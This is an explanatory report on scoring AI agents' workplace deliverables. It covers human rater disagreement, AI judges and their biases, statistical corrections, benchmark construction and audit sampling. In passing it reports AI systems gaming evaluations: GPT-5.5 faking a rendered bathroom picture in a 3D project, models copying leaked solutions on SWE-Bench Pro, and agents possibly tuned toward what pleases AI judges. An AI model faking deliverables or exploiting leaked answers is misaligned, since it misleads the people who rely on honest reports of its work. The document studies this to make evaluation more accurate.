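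The audit showed that a customer's price depended heavily on who handled the case, but it couldn't show which underwriters were wrong, because nobody knew the right premium. Some of the spread may come from converting risk into dollars, since two underwriters could rank ten firms in the same order and still charge very different amounts. The results come from one company, but the cases were routine, and the executives didn't know how much their own specialists disagreed. The head of purchasing may be just as wrong about her buyers, and she could find out by having five of them score the same ten memos without conferring.

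### Mistakes and different needs

The insurance company wanted one price for each risk, so it could treat variation in the prices as error. Judges of a memo may have good reasons to disagree. Suppose two buyers give a memo 84 and 86 because it compares prices well, while two plant managers give it 54 and 56 because it says little about late deliveries. The average is 70, which isn't close to any of the four scores. James warns against treating disagreement as mere noise and notes that researchers can record who gave each label instead of merging the labels into one.

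Disagreements caused by mistakes look different from those caused by different needs. A judge who scores the same memo 60 one week and 80 the next is being inconsistent. If a dispute about the notice period ends when somebody checks the contract, one side was wrong. But if plant managers repeatedly mark down memos for the same omission, even after checking the facts, they probably need something that the buyers don't. A client, a manager and a regulator could disagree about a financial report for the same reason, because the client wants a clear answer, the manager wants a low cost and the regulator wants a full record of how the analyst reached the figures.

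Kappa can't distinguish between these cases. Some evaluation methods also remove differences in need before anyone measures agreement. Peng and colleagues excluded criteria that call for subjective preferences, so they accept that their benchmark doesn't cover all the ambiguity of real use. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index had to judge as a reasonable client would. That makes verdicts more consistent, but a regulator might reject work that such a client would accept.

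There is a good case for reporting scores separately by role. If two buyers outvote a compliance officer, a majority verdict hides the one objection that could stop the company from using the memo. The agent's developer can also see from separate scores that the memo needs a section on deliveries, which an average of 70 wouldn't show. But the head of purchasing still has to make one decision, so somebody has to choose how much weight each role gets. Judges may also defend a careless reading as a difference in perspective, so a low score should come with a reason that others can check against the files.

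### What training and extra judges can gain

Training helps most when judges understand the instructions differently. Mazeika and colleagues revised their instructions and audited the evaluators until the evaluators agreed on at least 85% of a random subset of projects. Agreement with the final version was 94.4%. One rule was not to penalise an agent for a minor omission if the freelancer's work had a similar one, a case that two careful people could otherwise judge differently. But when most work is bad, instructions can also raise raw agreement by making evaluators more willing to fail it.

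Peng and colleagues tested four candidate teams of annotators for the research reports and five for the coding logs, hired the most accurate team for each, and went through its mistakes before the real work started. Where the hired annotators and an internal group disagreed, the researchers settled the label by rechecking the evidence, a step called adjudication. Measured against the final labels, the two groups averaged 94.5% accuracy on research reports and 90.5% on coding logs, giving met and unmet criteria equal weight. These figures may be slightly too high, because any mistake that both groups made went into the final labels unnoticed. The whole process took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per criterion.

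The other remedy is to average several judges' scores. Let r be the reliability of one judge, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between memos. Averaging k judges leaves those differences intact but divides the variation from random error by k. The reliability of the average is then

rₖ = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If one buyer's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the average of three buyers' scores has a reliability of 1.5/2, or 0.75. Five buyers give 0.83 and ten give 0.91, so later buyers add much less than the first few.

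The formula assumes that judges make independent errors, so it doesn't account for a bias they share. The value of r also depends on whether the same judges score every piece of work. If the same three buyers score every memo, a strict buyer lowers all the scores equally and the ranking doesn't change. If different buyers score different memos, differences in their strictness add error to the scores.

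Extra judges soon become expensive. On GDPval, four experts grading a task for the first time would together spend longer than the professional who did the work. A company may get better value for money from two judges, with a third grading only when the first two disagree.

### The best score to expect

An automated judge can agree with an expert more often than another expert does, although people often assume that agreement between experts sets a ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Suppose every verdict has a right answer and each expert finds it 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A perfect judge would agree with either of them 90% of the time.

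The same reasoning gives rough ceilings for the benchmarks. PRBench's 79.6% would mean each expert is right about 88% of the time, so a perfect judge would match a single expert on about 88% of criteria. For GDPval, ignoring ties, the figure is about 82%. Better labels raise the ceiling. If three experts are each right 90% of the time, a perfect judge would match their majority vote 97% of the time.

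*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on its true accuracy. That is reassuring only if the model doesn't share the annotators' mistakes. An automated judge that overrates polished work as much as they do would match their labels even where the labels are wrong.

Agents face a similar limit. If an agent's work were better than the professional's on every GDPval task, and graders recognised this 82% of the time, the agent would win only 82% of comparisons. The limit is higher when one deliverable is clearly better, because graders then make fewer mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's.

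All-or-nothing scoring makes the problem much worse. If a flawless answer has to meet 16 criteria and an expert marks each one correctly 88% of the time, the answer gets a perfect score only about 13% of the time. Real experts probably make fewer mistakes on answers that are plainly right, but 100% is still the wrong target. Human work doesn't reach it either, since software maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written code changes that projects had already merged.

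When judges have different needs, even the most skilled agent may be unable to satisfy them all. Suppose three buyers and two plant managers vote on every two-page memo. The buyers insist on a price comparison and the plant managers insist on a delivery analysis, but there is only room for one. No memo can then get more than three of the five votes. Asking the agent for two versions of the memo, one for each group, would remove this limit.

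## Using AI models as judges

A company can pay several experts to read a hundred supplier memos, but not the many thousands it might want to monitor or a developer might use in training. Evaluators therefore often use an automated judge, an AI model that scores deliverables in place of a human expert. Such a judge can check individual criteria well and still be badly wrong about the share of an agent's work that is acceptable.

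### From files to a score

Suppose the company wants an automated judge to score the supplier memo with a rubric. A program first has to convert the memo and its spreadsheet into a format the model can process, usually text or images. This conversion can lose information. If the program extracts only the values from the spreadsheet, the judge can't detect that the agent typed in a total instead of calculating it with a formula.

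The grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built for GDPval has software for opening many types of file, but no internet access. It can run only Python code, processes sounds other than speech poorly, and lacks some fonts, so some of the professionals' documents look different than they would on an ordinary computer. Because of such limits, the team marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable.

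The judge then receives the request, the work, and either one criterion or a second deliverable to compare with the first. Under the instructions for research reports in RuVerBench, the set of checks by Peng and colleagues, the judge should accept different wording with the same meaning, but answer "no" if the report covers only part of the criterion. The judge looks for evidence and answers "yes" or "no" with a short justification. For the memo, it might quote the sentence about Supplier A's renewal clause, which a person could check in seconds.

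Finally, a program combines the verdicts. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark that includes work in music and 3D software, uses ordinary code for its checks wherever it can and keeps AI judges mainly for creative work. The judge answers only narrow yes-or-no questions, for instance about the agent's image and a reference image, and code weights the answers and adds them up.

### Reading the work or operating it

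The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts judges that are limited to the material in their prompt with judges that are themselves agents and can gather evidence and run checks before giving a verdict. For example, a judge that reads only a memo about some contracts can tell that it gives a notice date, but it needs access to the contracts to check whether the date is right.

Even a judge that works in several steps can miss things that a direct check of the software would catch. For *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents on desktop software, people judged 120 completed tasks. An AI judge matched their verdicts on 95 tasks, while coded checks of the software's final state matched them on 113. Important mistakes can be tiny on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. But people can write such checks only if they know what the final state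 should be.

Some projects in the Remote Labor Index need a judge that can operate the software used to make them. For example, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect its geometry to discover that GPT-5.5 faked its picture of a bathroom. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI judges tend to fail at this because operating professional software is what agents do worst. If so, AI judges will be least reliable on the projects where agents most need checking.

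### How well judges check single criteria

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on RuVerBench and measured their balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because 698 of the 843 coding criteria were met. A judge that marked them all as met would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

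| Who judged | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI judge | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Researchers' internal group | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

On research reports, the best AI judge did about as well as people. On coding runs, people averaged 90.5, but the hired annotators scored much higher than the internal group. GPT-5.4 scored between the two groups, more than five points below the hired annotators.

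The coding logs were also longer, averaging about 49,400 tokens (word fragments) against 7,100 for the reports. Judges often accepted partial evidence as enough or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. They also replaced criteria with their own norms. For example, one criterion required the agent to address the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a run in English because the user had written in English.

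To save money, evaluators can ask a judge to check several criteria in one call. On research reports this made little difference, with changes ranging from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding runs, all six models tested did worse with four or five criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. The size of these losses is uncertain because the test used a fifth of the benchmark and probably included only about 30 unmet coding criteria. But the losses are consistent enough that checking one criterion at a time seems wise for long logs.

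Another option is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge is right 80% of the time on a particular criterion, a majority of three votes is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. If it is right only 30% of the time, those figures fall to 22% and 16%. Voting therefore makes a judge more consistent, both on criteria it usually gets right and on those it usually gets wrong. On coding runs, voting raised the judges' scores by up to 4.5 points, mostly within the first five votes. However, GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one, because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria and repeated voting settled on those wrong answers.

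Narrow criteria can also produce accurate totals. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests whether agents follow written instructions for a type of task. An AI judge and people both checked Claude Opus 4.8's work on 50 tasks, and they disagreed on only 3.6% of 941 decisions. People found that the agent fully completed 54% of the tasks when it had the instructions. Two runs of the judge gave 52% and 56%, each a difference of one task.

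Judging a long document as a whole is harder. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with experts on outputs that averaged about 9,250 tokens. Giving GPT-5.2 a rubric raised its accuracy from 47% to 71% when it ordered research reports by quality, but lowered it from 33% to 20% when it ranked scientific surveys by their content. A company that has tested a judge on one kind of document would need to test it again before using it on another.

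### Simple and elaborate judges

Developers have tried to improve judges with longer prompts and more steps. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five grading methods in the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, using four sets of expert-graded work: school essays, biology answers, logs of agents ordering DNA, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests. The simplest method gave the judge the experts' rubric and asked for a score in one call. The other four were having a model rewrite the rubric, checking the experts' rubric items one at a time, splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and tuning the prompt automatically on artificial examples.

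The simplest method generally did best. On the responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 9.8% of the scale with the simplest method, 23.5% with sub-criteria and 46.9% with automatic tuning. On the essays, the methods differed much less, except that automatic tuning again did badly. With the simplest method, GPT-4.1 also scored essays closer to the experts' grades than three non-expert graders did, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

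Most of the methods that failed had changed the experts' rubric or prompt, so this finding may not conflict with the advice to check one criterion at a time. Checking the experts' own items separately gave mixed results. On the biology answers, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, but GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, a rise that may be due to chance. All five judges were older models that don't reason at length before answering, so in late 2026 the study is better evidence for testing a simple judge first than for using any particular method.

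### Order, length and family

A judge that compares two memos may favour one because of its place in the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers, with each pair shown in both orders. A judge with no order bias would choose the first answer half of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from that, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Qwen gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so checking only its consistency would have made it look like a good judge.

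The bias can also change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points away from an even split in that study, but it showed a strong order bias when comparing summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026). Its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and for 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, judges on average favoured the first answer in every language. Since the direction varies, an evaluator can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the cost, and record a tie if the two verdicts conflict.

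Evidence on whether AI judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's choice and the difference in length (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). But when people in *PRIMEAPE* considered two answers equally good and the judge chose a winner, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. Judges may use length mainly to choose between answers that are otherwise close, as two competent supplier memos are likely to be. An average over all pairs could easily hide this.

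Judges can also favour work from their own model or its relatives. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this bias even where software tests determine whether code works. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time overall, so the ratio compares two small error rates. On HealthBench, however, the bias shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. The bias was larger when judges compared two answers directly.

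Some models don't favour their own answers when judging. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overrate its own answers than those of unrelated models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tend to score other models in their family higher, so using a different version of the same model as the judge may not remove the bias. GDPval's grader, which uses GPT-5, also agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models.

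*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that removing the names from the work reduced the bias by only about 8%. A likely explanation is that judges prefer the kind of answer they would write themselves, whether or not they recognise its source.

A panel of judges from different families works better. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five such judges, which reduced the bias without eliminating it. The verdict was at least as accurate as each judge alone. The leading judges on RuVerBench made mostly different mistakes, which overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding runs. A panel could therefore correct many errors that repeated votes from one judge would not, but it couldn't correct a weakness that all its members share, such as a preference for polished memos.

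### A judge meets newer agents

GDPval's grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes cancel out in a win rate.

The Center for AI Safety tested this kind of total directly in July 2026. It built a judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens the agent's and the professional's files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted a single strictness threshold until the judge accepted about as much work from four older models as human evaluators had, then used the judge on two newer models.

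| Whose work | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

On the benchmark's 240 projects, the judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 15. It still ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings. A developer could therefore use the judge to see that both new models were better than the older ones, but not to find out how often a client would accept their work.

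The match on the older models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers chose the threshold to produce it. A judge can also accept the right number of projects while choosing the wrong ones.

The overestimate was large partly because acceptable work was rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a judge accepts 90% of good work and wrongly accepts 13% of bad work. If 6.25% of the work is good, the judge accepts

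0.90 × 6.25% + 0.13 × 93.75% = 5.6% + 12.2% = 17.8%.

There are 15 bad deliverables for every good one, so more than two-thirds of the work the judge accepts is bad. If half of the deliverables were good, the same judge would accept 51.5% of all deliverables, which is close to the true share of 50%.

The judge's real error rates are unknown, but the totals in the table limit what they could be. The judge accepted only about 3% of the older models' work, so it can't have wrongly accepted much more than 3% of their bad work. Even if it accepted every good deliverable from GPT-5.5, it must also have accepted more than 12% of the bad ones. Its rate of wrongly accepting bad work therefore rose at least fourfold.

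Newer agents may fail in ways that are harder to see, as with the bathroom picture. The critic agent in the July setup may also have favoured work that looks good to an AI judge, whether or not a client would accept it. Telling these explanations apart would require running the judge on the same models' work with and without the critic.

### Correcting the judge's total

If evaluators know how often a judge is wrong, they can work back from its acceptance rate to the true one. Let θ be the true share of good work, p the share the judge accepts, q₁ the share of good work it accepts, and q₀ the share of bad work it rejects. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the sum of right and wrong acceptances,

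p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and solves it for the true share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for AI judges. With the illustrative error rates, the correction gives (0.1781 + 0.87 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.90 − 1), or 6.25%.

Evaluators need a sample with known answers to estimate an AI judge's error rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On a sample of 164 pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, assuming that the rates were the same throughout.

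Small errors in these rates greatly change the estimated share of good work when good work is rare. If people score 100 bad deliverables and find that the judge wrongly accepted 13, the true rate of wrong acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. The formula gives a 13% share of good work if the rate is 7%, and an impossible negative share if it is 21%.

A second correction, prediction-powered inference, uses the judge's verdicts to refine an estimate from a small human-scored sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes a version of it as

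estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other work − judge's average on the sample).

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 supplier memos and experts score a random 100 of them. The experts accept 60%, while the judge accepts 70% of the same memos and 74% of the other 900. The judge is too lenient, but its verdicts suggest that the sample was slightly weaker than the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60% + (74% − 70%), or 64%. Evaluators choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly correlated with the experts', λ is close to zero and the estimate stays near 60%, so a poor judge harms the estimate much less than under the first correction.

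Neither correction works if the human-scored sample comes from older agents whose work the judge assesses differently. Suppose the Center for AI Safety's judge accepted half of the older models' good work and 1.4% of their bad work, which would explain why it accepted about 3% of their work overall. Correcting its result for GPT-5.5 with these rates would give 34%, much further from the true 6.25% than the uncorrected 17.9%. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would give 3.3% + (17.9% − 3%), or 18.2%. Evaluators using it would count the whole rise in acceptances as better work, although most of the rise came from the judge's mistakes.

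Fiedler found a real case in which the same kind of mismatch made a comparison worse. The models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. An AI judge's uncorrected verdicts put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. Applying the first correction with one set of error rates for both models widened Qwen's false lead to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Prediction-powered inference with a separate sample for each model put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

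Evaluators therefore need some human scores for every new agent, and the judge may not save much work. On the Remote Labor Index, a random 60 of GPT-5.5's projects would include only about four acceptable ones, too few to show how often the judge recognises good work. Without a judge, three people who each spend the reported average of 11.4 minutes on each of the 240 projects need about 137 hours in total to evaluate a model. A judge saves much more work for a company with thousands of similar memos from one agent, as long as people score a new sample whenever the agent changes.

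## The records, environments and samples that scoring requires

To score one memo once, a company needs little more than a buyer with a free afternoon. To score every new agent, and to learn whether this month's memos are as good as last month's, it has to keep enough material to repeat the measurement. Xu and colleagues write a score as a function of the things a judge may need to see:

S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O)

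T is the task, E₀ the files and systems at the start, τ the record of the agent's steps, E the files and systems at the end, O the outcome (here, the memo) and V the method of judging. If the company keeps only the memo, it can't check later whether the agent opened Supplier A's contract.

The company therefore needs a store of tasks from its own work. Each task needs a frozen copy of its folder and of any system the agent uses, such as the purchasing database. The company also needs a log of each run. In Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log is a list of every model call, tool call and result. The system can add to the list but not edit it, so anyone can reconstruct the run afterwards. The judge needs software that opens every type of file as its reader would see it. Rubrics and judges need version numbers. If the average score rises from 74 to 79 in the month when somebody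 rewords a criterion and changes the judge, the company can't tell whether the work improved until it rescores the old memos with the new rubric and judge. When the judge can't settle on a score, the work should go into a queue for human review. Some tasks should stay private, so that neither the model's developer nor the staff who adjust the agent's instructions can prepare for them.

### Recovering tasks from past sessions

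Logs of past work are a good source of realistic tasks. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) began with 20,000 anonymised sessions from a coding-agent service, sampled about equally from each day in June and July 2026. The team labelled the 14,603 sessions that involved code by type of task, setting, technical field and user's role, picked 300 with a similar mix, and kept 129. The final cut favoured tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones. This makes differences between agents easier to detect, but an agent's average on the 129 tasks may differ from its success rate on ordinary requests.

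Restoring the files was harder because a log shows only the parts of the folder that the agent touched. AI agents copied file contents from the log, undid the session's changes, and filled gaps by inference or from public sources. They then repeated the original tool calls in each rebuilt workspace, and a judge scored how closely each result matched the recorded one. The average score was 0.92 out of 1, and 82.6% of the workspaces were acceptable.

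Such a replay tests only the steps that the first agent took. If that agent never opened Supplier C's inspection reports, the replay would succeed even if the rebuilt folder lacked them, but a more careful agent that looked for them would not find them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks lacked core files even after human checks. A company can avoid most of this problem by copying the folder when the request arrives.

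For *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recovered 200 tasks from sessions on an agent platform called DuMate. They cut each session off just before the chosen request and gave agents only the earlier messages and files. If the original agent had later overwritten a file, they restored the last version from before the cut, or dropped the task if they couldn't. Reviewers also looked for private data and leaked answers. For the supplier review, the obvious leak would be a copy of the analyst's finished memo in the folder. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had used leaks of this kind, copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

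Each DuMateBench run takes place in a container, an isolated copy of a computer's set-up, with fixed memory and a 30-minute limit. The researchers also imitate ordinary trouble, such as network failures and misleading files. In one experiment they added outdated, duplicate and conflicting files to the workspaces of five agent programs that all used Claude Opus 4.8. At the highest level of clutter, DuMate lost 1.7 points and a program called Hermes lost 20.1, which took Hermes from second place to fourth. If a company tidies its folders before freezing them, it may therefore choose the wrong agent. (DuMate came first with every model tested, but the tasks came from its own users' sessions, which may have helped.)

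The same experiment is a reason to log the software around the model as well as the model's name. Even without the added clutter, Opus 4.8 scored 85.5% in DuMate and 58.2% in another program, OpenClaw.

### Constructing a workplace

A company may have too few past requests, or folders too confidential to reuse. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to construct tasks instead. A model searches the public web for real documents from an occupation, then writes companion files, a request and a rubric with dozens of criteria. A separate agent does the work. For each criterion the agent fails, a model decides whether the cause was the agent, the task, the rubric, or some combination of these.

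Suppose the rubric for a supplier memo requires last year's reject rates, but the folder has no inspection reports. The task is at fault, so the system revises the request, the companion files or the rubric and tries again. It never alters the real documents. If a criterion still looks defective after three rounds, the system discards the task. It changes nothing in response to failures that it attributes only to the agent, because a good test should include things that agents get wrong.

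This procedure is better at catching criteria that are too strict than ones that are too lenient. It examines only the criteria that the trial memo failed, so a criterion such as "discusses the contracts" could remain even if any mention of a contract would satisfy it. The system's components also used the same model, GLM-5.2, so the checks may repeat errors made during construction.

Zhu and colleagues made 20,000 of these tasks to train agents, not to test them. Training a smaller model on records of GLM-5.2 doing the tasks raised its score on the professional benchmark APEX-Agents from 13.4% to 25.2%, so the tasks evidently teach something useful. Faulty tasks matter more in a test, though, because five out of 50 can move a score by ten percentage points.

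### Fixed checks and a judge for each file type

Niu and colleagues score the work in two ways, one of which uses fixed checks that a program can run. Their 200 tasks have 1,257 of these checks, about six each. Roughly 93% test only whether a file exists, has a valid format or contains required content. A memo with an invented reject rate could pass every check of this kind.

An AI judge assesses the rest, with separate methods for text documents, presentations, spreadsheets, PDFs, images, audio and video. It receives the formulas in a spreadsheet, for example, and sample frames from a video. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, or answers "cannot assess" if it lacks the evidence. If P is the share of fixed checks passed and J the judge's average as a share of full marks, then

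final score = 0.3P + 0.7J.

Suppose the agent's spreadsheet passes every fixed check and earns full marks on four of five equally weighted criteria. The fifth concerns a chart that the judge can't see. Niu and colleagues count "cannot assess" as zero, so J is 0.8 and the final score is 0.86. Leaving the criterion out would make the score 1. Counting it as zero stops an agent from gaining by withholding evidence, which is reasonable if the agent never made the chart. But if the judge's software failed to display the chart, the agent loses 0.14 for a failure it didn't cause. The company should record which of the two happened and send display failures to the human queue.

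### Returning work before anyone receives it

A grader can also check work during the run. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced such a feature, Outcomes, in May. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the user supplies a description of the deliverable and a rubric. A separate grader, which doesn't share the agent's working context, checks the work against each criterion and returns a list of failures. The agent then revises and resubmits. The limit is three rounds by default and can be raised to 20. The run ends when the grader passes the work, when the rounds run out, or when the grader finds that the rubric doesn't apply to the work.

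*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) gives a worked example, a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The rubric required a charging company's net profit or loss, cited from its official annual or quarterly report. The first draft cited a news article, so the grader returned it. The second cited a document on the US financial regulator's website, but it was only a press release the company had filed there. The third cited the annual report and passed, about 13 minutes after the start. If the rubric had asked only for "a named operator's economics", the news article would have been good enough.

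Nowicki and Bhat say that graders usually fail by approving everything. They recommend asking for evidence that the grader has to find. For the supplier memo, the instruction might be "open Supplier A's contract and confirm the notice date" instead of "check that the memo covers notice periods".

Anthropic reports that Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points in its own tests. Shi and colleagues found a similar average gain, 10.05 points, when 19 combinations of model and agent program revised their work using feedback from a rubric. In the comparison runs, a second attempt without the feedback helped less. But the same judge scored both the first attempts and the revisions, and not every revision helped. With Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, 71 of the 129 tasks improved and 34 declined. It therefore makes sense to keep every draft, since the last one may not be the best.

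Repeated grading also gives a bad memo more chances to pass. Suppose the agent can't correct a wrong termination fee, and each fresh grader has a 10% chance of missing it. The memo then has a 27% chance of being approved within three rounds (1 − 0.9³) and an 88% chance within 20. The share of memos that are approved is therefore a poor measure of quality. The company still needs people, or at least a different judge, to score a sample of the memos.

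### Faulty tasks

An agent may fail a task because the task itself is flawed. The best evidence comes from coding benchmarks, which might seem easy to get right. SWE-bench gives a model a problem that programmers have already fixed in an open-source project, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

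Even so, many of the 500 were faulty. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, which caused many correct fixes to fail.

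Models could pass some of these tests if the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the project's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. This is a strong reason to use a private test set. A company's own folders are less likely to be in a model's training data, unless the company publishes them or lets the model's developer train on its sessions.

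OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI investigators examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A parallel review with five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

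Another auditor checked the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, according to the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The two audits may disagree less than they seem to, because OpenAI also counted tests that were too weak to reject bad fixes. Without the tasks where weak tests were the main fault, OpenAI's figures fall to 23.3% and 24.7%, close to the top of the other auditor's range.

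Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard come with an audit trail containing audit results, hidden requirements, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A company could apply the same rule to its internal scores. When every agent fails a criterion, the company should first check whether a buyer could meet it using the same folder.

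### How many memos to audit

Once the tasks and criteria are sound, the company has to decide how much work to check. Suppose experts audit a random 100 supplier memos and find 80 acceptable. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. The true share of acceptable memos is probably between about 72% and 88%. If 75 out of 100 are acceptable the next month, the fall could easily be chance.

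To detect a real fall from 80% to 75%, the company needs far more audits in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Larger falls take far fewer audits to detect, about 290 per period for a fall to 70% and about 80 for a fall to 60%.

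These figures assume that the memos' faults are independent. If memos come in batches of ten from similar folders, and one misreading tends to spoil several in a batch, the company needs a larger sample. With a correlation of 0.1 between memos in a batch, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, to about 2,070.

The company can compare two agents using fewer tasks if it runs both on its store of frozen tasks. Suppose only the old agent succeeds on 8% of tasks and only the new agent succeeds on 3%. The difference is again five points, but the agents both succeed or both fail on the other 89%, so differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. About 340 tasks are then enough, instead of 1,090 for each agent. This test can show that a new agent is worse on the stored tasks, but the company still needs to sample current work to find out whether the memos have become worse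 because its requests have changed.

### Random samples and risky cases

Reviewers naturally want to spend their time on memos that are likely to be wrong or expensive. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 memos in a month, and the company flags 50 because the contracts are large or the AI judge was unsure. Buyers check all 50 and find 30 unacceptable. They also check a random 100 of the other 950 and find ten unacceptable. The estimate for the whole month weights each group by its size:

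0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10% = 12.5%.

If the company simply pooled its 150 reviews, it would report that 27% of memos were unacceptable, more than twice the better estimate. OpenAI's 59.4% needs similar care, because the auditors chose problems that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited problems are also faulty.

Random sampling alone would be a poor safeguard, because a random 100 of the 1,000 memos would include only about three of the 30 bad ones that were flagged. The other 27 would go to the head of purchasing uncorrected. But if the company used only targeted review, nobody would learn about the 95 or so bad memos that were not flagged. The random sample can also show which kinds of bad memo go unflagged. If several of its ten bad memos involve contracts in a foreign currency, the company can start flagging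 memos about such contracts.

### What scoring costs

Lawyers spent about 242 hours making 3,069 judgements for *JudgmentBench*. The researchers value this time at $48,500, counting lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour and the others at $125. At $1,000 for every hour, the total would be about $242,000. Peng and colleagues needed 500 hours for RuVerBench, about twice as long.

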